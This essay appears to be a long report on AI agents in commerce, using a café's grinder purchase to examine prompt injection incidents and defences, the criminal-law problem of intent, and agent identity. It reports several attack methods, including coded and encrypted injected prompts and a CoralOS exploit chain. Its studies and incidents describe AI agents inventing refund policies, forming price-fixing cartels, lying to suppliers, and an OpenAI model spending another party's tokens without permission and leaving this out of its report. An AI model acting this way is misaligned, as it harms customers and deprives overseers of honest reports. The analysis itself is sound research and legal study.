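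The agent was asked for four SOL, worth about $320, but sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after itself, roughly 52 million tokens. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, cite the operator's estimate of about $450,000, some 1,400 times the request, and note that the incident was reported as an error. SolanaFloor says the transfer followed session resets. According to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), observers suspected a decimal or interface mistake. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, and selling all of them at once would probably have pushed the price down.

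If the uncle did not exist, the stranger told an ordinary lie, but that lie would explain only $320 of the loss, because nobody had asked for the rest. In the Grok and Bankrbot case, by contrast, the attacker got the transfer they had ordered in the coded message.

### How often injection works now

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt both incidents offline, along with about a hundred others, and ran current models on them. For nearly every incident, they also built a control version without the suspected cause. None of the five main models repeated either transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, repeated both. They ran each incident only a few times, so the five models could still have a failure rate of up to 11% to 20% on cases like these.

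Prompt injection in general still occurs. In 43 of the rebuilt incidents, an agent followed text from an untrusted source, and most of these incidents did not involve payments. The table shows the share of test sessions that ended in harm. In the control versions, that share was at most 1% in every group.

| Model | Injected text | Malicious or altered tool | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
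| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

The middle column should worry the café more than the first. It covers tools that were malicious from the start or that somebody changed after approval, such as a payment plug-in that becomes malicious after an update. The last column covers ordinary accidents like Lobstar Wilde's. Of 72 recorded incidents that hurt someone outside a test, 62 were accidents with no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Most of the known injections are researchers' demonstrations, but criminals are trying them too. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

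A small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) comes closer to the café's situation. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Haiku model each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through six tasks that contained an injection. In eight of the twelve runs, the model did not follow the injection. Both models ignored a spoofed invoice with a poisoned address, which is almost exactly the café's case. Haiku reported that it tried to follow two other injections before a safety filter blocked it. Both models also proposed a deposit to a fake "bridge" (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that the documentation had recommended. The researchers had told the models that the wallet was on a testbed, which may have made them more careful.

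*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a November 2026 study of text injected into product documents, reports much higher success rates, at 65.1% across 3,000 trials and 62.8% in those on procurement. The models were producing compliance paperwork and made no payments, so these rates measure corrupted documents rather than stolen money. Injections that made the model falsify the content worked best, with a 74% success rate in procurement.

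Agents can also lose money without any hidden text. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models tiny amounts of real stablecoins to buy data from simulated sellers. Some sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps of various kinds it met. A café that compared agents only on their resistance to hidden instructions would miss these differences.

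Results from a year ago are a poor guide to current models. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) found that injections designed to obtain money or favours from airline support agents succeeded about 56% of the time. In one example from *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks on OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 repeated planted bad security advice to the user, while GPT-5.6 recognised the injection and continued the task.

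Even a low success rate can be profitable, because the attacker writes the text once and many agents may read it. If 10,000 purchasing agents read a poisoned page and 1% of them send £900 to the wrong account, the thief collects £90,000.

### Defences and what they cost

Better training requires no work from the café's owner, and it seems to explain much of the improvement. But the café loses business if training makes the model too suspicious. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, a price-quoting tool contained a demand for a bogus fee. Opus ignored the demand and made the trade, while Haiku abandoned the task.

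Providers can also filter text before the model acts on it, but the filter has to detect the attack. Morse code is an obvious way to evade a filter, and encryption is another. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher used encryption against Grok three months after the Bankrbot theft. The researcher put encrypted instructions and the key on a web page. Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page, then sent the user's personal data to an outside address. Wang, Alam and colleagues likewise found that rephrased attacks got past checks on the wording of an agent's action.

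A sturdier defence separates instructions from data, as databases do. Hua and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL, in which fetched text cannot change the agent's sequence of steps. For the café, one component would read only the owner's request and write a plan: find three grinders, compare them, and pay the chosen supplier at the account on file. Another component would read the suppliers' pages, but could only fill in blanks such as the price. White text on an invoice could not add a step to the plan. A supplier could still get a false wattage into a blank, so this does little against lying. The agent also cannot change its plan when a page contains a good reason to, such as a genuine notice that the supplier has moved banks.

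The owner could instead approve each payment. In the tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, user confirmation and tracking where data came from each reduced the harm to zero. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. A real owner, confirming payments between serving customers, might well tap "yes" without reading. Having to check every payment would also make the agent less useful.

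A list of permitted payees, enforced by ordinary code outside the model, doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, such a list stopped the fake-bridge deposit. But it causes problems when a new payee is genuine. Hua and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplies her address. Their rule flagged the email because the address was not on the list. Similarly, a café whose grinder has just broken may well need to buy from a supplier it has never paid before.

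Bankr's remedy, blocking a particular agent, is easy to apply but protects only against agents that somebody thought to list. Bankr's block was also lost in a single rewrite. The café couldn't block all agents without also blocking the supplier's sales agent.

### Theft, fraud or hacking

A prosecutor would have to choose a charge for the Bankrbot attacker, and none of the English offences fits perfectly. No reported English case seems to have dealt with prompt injection yet.

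Under the Theft Act 1968, theft means dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive them of it permanently. Appropriation is the difficult element here because the café's own agent sends the money. In *R v Briggs* (2004), a woman had tricked elderly relatives into authorising a transfer of the proceeds of their house sale. The Court of Appeal quashed her theft conviction, reasoning that a victim who is tricked into paying still makes the payment, so the trickster has not appropriated anything. A prosecutor could reply that an AI agent makes no choice in the legal sense and is more like a tool the thief uses. English law already takes a similar view of a small child whom an adult sends to steal.

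A theft conviction may be easier to obtain for tokens, because the Act also covers someone who gets property without stealing it and later treats it as their own. The Bankrbot attacker sold the tokens almost immediately. The prosecution would still have to show that the tokens belonged to someone else, and both Bankr and xAI had distanced themselves from the wallet. The company behind Grok's account seems the best candidate for owner.

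Fraud fits the café's invoice better. If the white text says that the supplier has a new bank account, it is a false statement made to get money, and English law no longer requires a human to have believed it. A bare order to pay is harder to treat as fraud, because an order is neither true nor false. But the Fraud Act also covers implied representations. In the Grok case, the order reached Bankrbot from Grok's account, which implied that the wallet's owner had given it, and the attacker knew otherwise. The defence would argue that the attacker had posted a puzzle on a public website and made no claim. The gifted token, the coded message and the quick sale would make that hard to believe. German prosecutors could avoid the problem because computer fraud under section 263a also covers other unauthorised interference with data processing, which requires no false statement.

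The third candidate is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Grok was meant to read public posts, so the attacker plainly had permission to send it one, but liability depends on how far that permission went.

*DPP v Lennon* (2006) answers this fairly well. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the trial judge dismissed the case because an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court disagreed, holding that a company that runs a server consents to receiving messages, but not to receiving ones sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, permission to post something for Grok to read does not include permission to operate Grok's wallet. The prosecution would have to prove that the attacker knew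 this, and that moving the tokens counts as access to a program or data. The Act defines access broadly enough to include using a program.

Lennon was charged under section 3, which now covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, a computer's operation or the reliability of its data. In the Bankrbot case, the defence could argue that nothing was impaired, because the bot processed a payment order as Bankr had built it to. A possible answer comes from *Zezev* (2002), where the High Court observed that a computer becomes unreliable if it records information as coming from one person when it came from another, which is very nearly what Bankrbot did.

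Prompt injection could be harder to prosecute under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorised access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that a person who enters through an open gate for a bad purpose does not "exceed authorized access". An attacker who posted the injected prompt where anyone may post could argue that the gate was open. Another part of the Act punishes sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, but it is debatable whether an unwanted transfer counts as damage. Wire fraud would probably be the safer charge, if prosecutors could identify a false statement.

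A dishonest supplier could exploit the gaps between these offences. Suppose it hides a line on its product page telling agents to choose its grinder, but describes the machine accurately, charges the advertised £900 and delivers on time. It has told no lie, and the café that bought the grinder got what it paid for. Only a computer misuse charge might succeed, and the court would have to decide whether a café that lets its agent read product pages has consented to the agent receiving hidden instructions from them.

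The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens could be a thief under English law, even without having sent a hidden instruction. The Theft Act covers people who receive property by another's mistake, have a duty to return it and dishonestly keep it. The Court of Appeal applied that rule in 1984 to a police officer whose employer had overpaid her. A prosecutor would need to show that the stranger realised the transfer was a mistake, which would be fairly easy because the stranger had asked for only $320. Proving that there was a mistake would be harder, because Pash had not decided to send anything and the agent that did may have no beliefs to be mistaken about.

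## Agents that lie or steal without being told to, and the question of intent

Suppose nobody at the supplier told the sales agent to say the motor is 650 watts. The product sheet correctly lists 350, the manager has never discussed motors with the agent, and the agent's instructions are to sell kitchen equipment at a good profit. The agent says 650 anyway, and the café's agent places the order. The café has received the same false statement as before, but this time no person at the supplier lied.

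Some wrong answers are plain mistakes, which should hurt the seller about as often as they help. It is more worrying if an agent's errors mostly help it make the sale, or if it invents a reason to keep a customer's money. Researchers spent much of 2026 looking for that behaviour, mostly in simulated businesses.

### Vending machines, auctions and coffee

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs, put 20 commercial models in charge of a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four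 and could email their rivals. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, but neither encouraged nor forbade breaking rules.

Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, or by citing company policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a price-fixing cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning, and Soltes reports that some began dismissing refund requests without review because considering them cost money.

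The Gazette describes kinds of misconduct but not how often each model engaged in them. Andon Labs has published some rates from its own tests. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the firm's internal business simulations. It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly earlier model from the same developer, behaved better but made less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that the testers found no deception.

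Another result suggests that honesty need not reduce profits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over six competitive runs GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 to customers and Claude Opus 5 only $8.54, yet Sol came out ahead. In one of those runs, Opus 5 had worked out that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty.

However, warning an agent about penalties may not help. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing agents subject to environmental rules, and found that stating the penalty could lead an agent to treat a legal duty as a calculation, one that favoured breaking the rule.

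Older models also fixed prices without being told to. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, 75% of Grok 4's games scored at least 7 on the paper's illegality scale, compared with 32% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

Each of these studies required a definition of wrongdoing. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent made a false claim if it denied a remedy that the written policy granted, or invented a fee, a deadline or a technical obstacle. Steering the customer elsewhere or leaving something out did not count. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies artificial urgency and misleading framing separately, as "manipulation", if the statement can't be shown to be false. The Fraud Act covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones, so a count of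 false claims could miss conduct that a prosecutor might charge. It could also include innocent mistakes, since the second study's definition of deception includes impossible arithmetic, such as a $50 profit on $20 of revenue.

Sometimes a counterparty prevents fraud by refusing to take part. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. When the researchers pressured them to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, which inflate a firm's revenue or income without any real business. Such trades need a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to join them. Sonnet and Astra were the two highest earners.

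A buyer agent has less chance to refuse if it cannot see the problem. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers checked each choice against the tool's recorded outputs and found that the sellers distorted the market without being told to. The café's agent is in the same position as these buyers when it chooses a grinder from a product page.

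These experiments are better evidence that agents can behave this way than of how often they do in real shops. A model may treat a simulated market as a game in which breaking a truce is a legitimate move. A careful business would also add instructions about honesty and the law. Still, a busy manager could easily tell an agent to "maximise profit", and the results differ so much between models from the same developer that a business can learn little about this year's version by testing last year's.

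### The OpenAI wallet incident

One agent has spent a real outsider's tokens without permission, though they were worth very little. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain where running code requires fees in test tokens. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. The model tried to get free tokens and failed, then used someone else's wallet.

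The logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and went ahead partly because the tokens had no cash value. It completed the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, on 25 September, while auditing old runs, and disclosed it in October. The company has since blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring. It saw the main danger in the model's reasoning, which treated a guess that the spending would do no harm as the owner's consent.

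This differs from the Grok and Bankrbot theft because no attacker was involved, and from Lobstar Wilde's very large transfer because the tokens paid for what the model was trying to do. A human contractor who did the same could face a charge of theft in England, where stolen property has no minimum value. The contractor's notes about permission, and the silence in the final report, would be useful evidence of dishonesty. But nobody at OpenAI knew about the spending until September, so the only notes of that kind came from the model.

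### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). According to Just Security, an online law journal, society usually reserves criminal punishment for people who deliberately did something prohibited, because the punishment can be so severe. American lawyers often call the knowledge that fraud requires *scienter*. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, lists the four degrees of guilty mind in the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

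The English fraud offence requires dishonesty, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be false, so carelessness is not enough.

It is hard to find anyone with fraudulent intent behind the unprompted "650 watts" statement. The manager did not know about it. The provider's staff wanted an agent that sells things but did not want it to lie. The developer's staff had probably never heard of the supplier. The agent produced the statement, but it is property, so a court cannot try it. Paul, Weiss' *Katherine Forrest Discusses Potential for Prosecution of AI Agents With NPR* (2026) confirms that there is currently no legal basis for holding a model accountable.

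The wording of the Fraud Act 2006 makes this worse because it covers false statements made to a machine but has no provision for a machine that makes a false statement nobody planned.

Soltes told the Gazette that agents' reasoning logs can sometimes read like evidence of a guilty mind. The logs may well help investigators, but they are no more reliable than the reasons an agent records for a purchase. Even an accurate log would only show what happened inside the software, and only a person or a company can be convicted. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* makes the related point that American regulators were right when they announced in 2023 that there is no AI exemption from the law, but that this does not make existing law adequate.

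### Looking for a guilty person or company

The oldest solution is to treat the agent as an innocent instrument. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to be involved. This approach suits AI agents quite well because it applies even when the instrument acts unexpectedly or cannot itself commit a crime.

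But the mother had meant to kill. The doctrine attributes an act carried out by someone or something else to a person with guilty intent. When an AI agent lies without being told to, there may be no such person, and the doctrine would then not apply.

A prosecutor might instead argue that putting the agent to work was reckless. In English criminal law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it. Fraud comes close to this, because it is enough to know that a statement "might be" false. Suppose the sales agent misstates a specification in one reply out of 1,000 and the manager knows it. Read literally, the Act would cover every reply, since the manager knows that any of them might be false, and almost anyone who runs a language model would meet that part of the test. Courts would have to rely on the requirement of dishonesty to distinguish fraud from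 ordinary use. Most people would not call the manager dishonest for tolerating one error in 1,000 and correcting those that come to light. They might do so if one reply in five were wrong and the errors always overstated the wattage.

The defendant must also intend to gain *by making the representation*. The manager hoped to gain from the agent's sales in general, and it is hard to treat that as an intention to gain from a sentence the manager never saw. Legislators could create an offence of recklessly deploying an agent that defrauds people, and Gervais and Nay favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. Such an offence would cover more people, but it would also expose honest businesses to prosecution over software that nobody can make fully reliable. Soltes adds a practical objection that if managers are responsible for everything an agent does, they will want to supervise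 every decision, and much of the saving from using an agent will disappear.

Two rules in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 hold companies responsible for fraud, but both require a person to have committed an offence, so neither applies when only software has misbehaved. Under the first, an English company commits fraud when a senior manager does so while acting within their authority. The second makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud by people who work for them.

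American law is more generous to prosecutors. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court let a jury add together what different employees knew in order to decide what the bank knew. On that approach, a warehouse worker at the supplier who knows that the motor draws 350 watts and a clerk who sees the agent's 650 in the order record might between them give the company knowledge of the falsehood. But American courts have generally been unwilling to assemble an intention to defraud in this way, and English judges rejected the idea in the 1950s, in a civil case about deceit. Adding the agent's own records would be harder still, because it would first have to count as someone whose knowledge belongs to the company. (Contract law has its own rules on that point.)

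Price-fixing is easier to prosecute than fraud in one respect. Daniel Glad described the thinking of the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcers in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026. He said that when conspirators use agents, even agents that coordinate with each other, intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to the system and rely on it. In his view, saying "the model did it" does not end the inquiry. He added that under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, the government must prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that anyone knew it was a crime.

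This works well against a manager who uses an agent to do what the manager could not lawfully do in person, but much less well if the supplier's agent and a rival's agent agree on £900 for grinders by themselves. Glad's test is whether a person "knowingly used a system" for the purpose, and neither manager did. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that applying criminal law to pricing algorithms remains untested in court, and that a 2015 case ended in a plea deal. That case began with human conspirators, since the defendant, David Topkins, had agreed with other sellers to fix the price of posters online and then used software to carry out the agreement.

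### Using the agent's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an agent's independence hides the human choices behind it, and that courts can identify those choices by examining how the agent works. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care taken by the people behind it. A diagram called an "operational agency graph" would then trace how developers, deployers, users and other agents contributed to the harm.

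In the grinder example, an expert might find that the provider had tuned the agent to close sales, that the agent tended to quote higher figures when a buyer hesitated, and that nothing checked its answers against the product sheet. Those findings would be valuable evidence. The graph could also help a careful provider defend itself if it showed that the provider had built in such a check and the supplier had switched it off.

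The proposal also addresses the danger that blame falls on whichever human was nearest. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

None of the three proxies measures what a person knew. An honest sales agent also pursues sales and predicts what buyers will do. Weak safety design suggests carelessness, which matters a great deal in a claim for compensation but does not amount to fraud. If a jury treated the proxies as intent, it could convict a manager of a serious dishonesty offence for buying poor software. Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a way to organise evidence, and it is much more convincing in that role than as a substitute for proof of a guilty mind.

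Gervais and Nay think the law has never used intent simply to describe what went on in someone's head. American courts enforce contracts that one side claims to have signed as a joke, and companies can commit crimes although they have no minds. They therefore think courts should ask when it makes sense to *treat* an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or firms behind it, without making the agent a legal person.

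Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments of their own, which tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal as obstacles increase and whether they develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They argue that software can have legally relevant intentions without being conscious. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, American law professors whom they cite, instead call AI programs risky agents without intentions. One approach to such agents is to ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonableness.

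Gervais and Nay have a strong case on contracts, because the other party needs to be able to rely on what an agent says. Criminal law is different because a conviction also expresses blame. A company has no mind, but convicting one has usually depended on what some human inside it did and thought. Calling the agent's lie intentional does not show that the supplier's manager deserves punishment for it. Gervais and Nay seem to accept this, since they prefer to rely on recklessness and endangerment in criminal cases, and both depend on what people did before the lie.

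### Four versions of the wattage lie

In each version below, the sales agent gives the café's agent the same false figure and the café buys the grinder. Only the manager's instructions and knowledge change.

The case is easy if a manager told the agent to lie. The manager is guilty of fraud, and the agent is an innocent instrument. The supplier is probably guilty too if the manager is senior enough. But software makes the crime easier to commit, because a human salesperson might have refused. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The problem persists in newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier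 models assisted with fraud in test scenarios.

**The manager told the agent to sell at any cost.** The manager's guilt depends on what they meant by that. If they meant it as an unspoken order to lie, a jury can find that they had the necessary knowledge, and Glad's point about knowingly using a system applies. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Augunas* (2013) that someone who wilfully shuts their eyes to obvious doubts about a statement knows that it might be false, but that it is not enough that they ought to have realised this. A manager who sincerely expected only hard bargaining is not guilty.

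People were more likely to cheat when they could leave the cheating to an AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the delegation study's researchers work. The effect, found across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, was especially strong when people could set a broad goal without spelling out the dishonest step. A prosecutor could use that research to explain why a manager might choose a vague instruction, but it would not prove what this manager was thinking.

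**The manager knew that the agent lied.** Three customers complained in October that their grinders were weaker than the agent had promised. The manager checked the logs, saw that the customers were right and left the agent running over Black Friday because sales were up. No one told the agent to lie, but the manager knew that it might give the next buyer a false figure and wanted the money that this would bring in. A conviction looks likely because the manager kept using the agent to make statements on the supplier's behalf, although the defence would say that the manager made no statement to the café. *R v Miller* (1983) is a rough parallel. A squatter accidentally set a mattress alight, noticed, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then chose to do nothing about it.

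The case is harder if the October complaints went to the agent's provider, which told nobody. The supplier is then innocent, and the provider's executives are the ones who knew. The Fraud Act covers a gain for someone else as well as for oneself, so a prosecutor could argue that the executives committed fraud through both an innocent agent and an innocent supplier. The executives would reply that they only sold software and had no part in this sale. That reply is weaker if the provider takes a commission on each order.

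The agent had never lied before, it had answered thousands of questions correctly, the manager had tested it and nobody had complained. Under present law, nobody has committed fraud. The café may still be able to recover its money in a civil claim, and the supplier could face a lesser charge. The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 make misleading advertising to businesses an offence without requiring a guilty mind, and their definition of advertising is broad enough to include a sales pitch. But the regulations refer to deceiving traders, so the question of whether software can be deceived could arise again. A supplier that took all reasonable precautions would also have a defence if the false figure was an accident.

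The fourth case can quickly turn into the third. If the manager reads the log that evening, sees "650 watts" and ships the grinder without correcting the figure, the prosecution can argue that the supplier was still making the statement when the manager learned it was false. A manager who never reads the logs is safer from a fraud charge, so long as there was no obvious reason to look. OpenAI learned what its model had done only because it audited old runs, and a small supplier that would rather not know could decide not to audit.

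## Impersonation, copies and throwaway identities

Suppose the café's owner finds out about the false wattage and tells the purchasing agent never to deal with that sales agent again. Within a week, the supplier has moved its sales agent to a newer model, rewritten its instructions and replaced its keys (the secret codes it uses to sign messages). The supplier has also started four copies of the agent to cope with demand, and a larger firm is buying the supplier. It is not obvious which of these agents the café should refuse, or whether any of them is the one that lied.

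### Which agent did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. By the time the FBI arrives, the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection.

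They list six reasons why agents are hard to count. Agents work in swarms, and a swarm may mix models from several companies. An agent's parts can be replaced one at a time, like the planks of the Ship of Theseus. Some agents last for seconds and others for years. A copy may include only the model or also its instructions and memory, and once there are two copies, it is unclear which is the original. Nobody can read an agent's goals directly from the model, so observers have to infer them from its behaviour.

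Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can reward and punish the agents themselves. They think the law will need both, because no owner can supervise every decision. But a punishment only deters if it reaches the right target. In their example, Anna gets the blame for whatever she or her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

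One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but it would act only through a digital certificate. The AI manager with the main key could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and the codes needed to check signatures. An order carrying the certificate would bind the A-corp, which could not object that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority. An order without the certificate would not legally count as an act of the A-corp.

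The café can therefore treat the sales agent as the same agent next week if it acts under the same registration, even if its model, its instructions or the number of copies has changed. If the business changes hands, the registry shows the new owner.

Financial pressure is supposed to give A-corps thick identity. An AI manager needs computing power and other resources whatever its goals are, so it would share its keys only with agents likely to spend the A-corp's money on the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear, and each of the rest would behave like a single agent that responds to fines and damages.

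That part is much more doubtful. The money belongs to the human owners, who can take it out as dividends, so a fine may not take away anything the AI manager could have used. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest that owners might pay their AI managers a kind of salary. Agents that do respond to penalties may respond in the wrong way, like the purchasing agents that treated a fine as a cost worth paying.

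Arbel and colleagues also reject the objection that they treat software as a person, replying that their argument requires only that it behave in goal-directed ways, not that it have feelings. Another objection is that an agent might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop, and that an A-corp would help it build up resources in the meantime. They reply that governments can confiscate openly held resources more easily than hidden ones. They would use taxes, redistribution and regulation to deal with the danger that A-corps come to own much of the economy. The law professor Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime and could move to wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues think large countries could prevent this by controlling access to their markets and to computing power.

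For the café, limited liability is a more immediate problem. The owners of an A-corp would normally lose only what they had put in, so an A-corp with £50 in its account could take £900 for a grinder and leave almost nothing to recover. Courts could pursue owners who used an A-corp to hide fraud or gave it too little capital, but few cafés would go to court over £900. The owner could also register a new A-corp the next day. Arbel and colleagues' main answer, again in a footnote, is that registering and funding each new one would cost money.

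### What an impostor can fake

In 2026, ChatGPT recommended copycat sites that impersonated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. The brand name was genuine, and years of articles and reviews connected it with shoes. Software that checked only whether a page looked like a Russell & Bromley shop would have accepted the copies. It also needed to check whether the brand's new owner controlled the web address, which could not be determined from the page alone.

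Faking a brand's agent may be easier still, because the fraudster has no shop front to copy and needs only a listing in a directory that the café's agent consults. Louck's *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 33 flaws across three systems for agents that trade: CoralOS, a server that coordinates teams of agents; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building them; and Google's payment protocol AP2. The flaws are in the software around the language model, so a better model would not remove them.

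Louck combined three of the flaws in an attack on CoralOS. The platform accepted service descriptions from an outside marketplace without checking that they were genuine. It also exposed each agent's password in its logs, where Louck found one within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session. Finally, it accepted whatever payment address a remote server supplied. An attacker could therefore plant a false listing, take over the agent's session and collect the money, while the records showed a normal payment.

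Fetch.ai's agents have identifiers tied to cryptographic keys, which should make them harder to impersonate. But the software looked up each agent's network address in a central directory, and *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it did not check that the address belonged to the intended agent. A café's agent could have the correct identifier for a supplier and still contact an address that a thief had put in the directory.

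Only six of the 33 flaws are failures to verify a listing or a payee. Most of the others concern excessive permissions or simultaneous requests. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems, but established nearly all of the AP2 ones by analysing the protocol's reference code, which developers use as a model. The total is therefore not a count of flaws in operating shops. Louck tested the default settings, which do not include a list of permitted payees. An add-on filter that Louck built stopped most of the attacks without any change to the three systems.

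An impostor can also pretend to act for a buyer. If the supplier gives regular customers 30 days to pay, a thief's agent could order three grinders in the café's name, have them sent to a lock-up garage and leave the café with the bill. Bankrbot made a mistake similar to the supplier's when it treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Uncertainty about whom an agent acts for can also help a dishonest principal, because a café owner who regrets buying a grinder could deny that the agent was the café's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of denial among the threats that an identity system has to handle.

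Ramil and colleagues also describe an agent that registers properly and earns a high reputation before its model is secretly replaced by a malicious one. Its name, keys and ratings are genuine, so checking them doesn't reveal the replacement. Honest suppliers change models too, and even two models from one developer can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when sellers asked them to pay twice. A rating earned with one model is therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model and monitoring the agent's behaviour, but the fingerprint would also change with every honest update.

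In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. The name comes from a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. Suppose the supplier takes 20% off a customer's first order. Somebody with 200 agents could place 200 first orders for grinders and collect £36,000 in discounts. The same agents could reserve all the stock, or buy trivial items and leave five-star reviews. Each might have a valid registration, so the supplier could check them one at a time without discovering that they all belong to the same person.

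### Agents that pass for human shoppers

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant presented itself to Amazon's servers as an ordinary Google Chrome browser, and that Perplexity quickly released an update to get around Amazon's attempt to block it. Perplexity replied publicly that a customer's assistant has the same permissions as the customer and does not need to announce itself.

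The customer's identity, account, card and order in this dispute were all genuine, and only the software was disguised. A shop can still have good reasons to want to know when an agent is shopping. Some fraud checks rely on human patterns of typing and clicking, and in a later dispute it may matter whether the customer or the agent chose the item.

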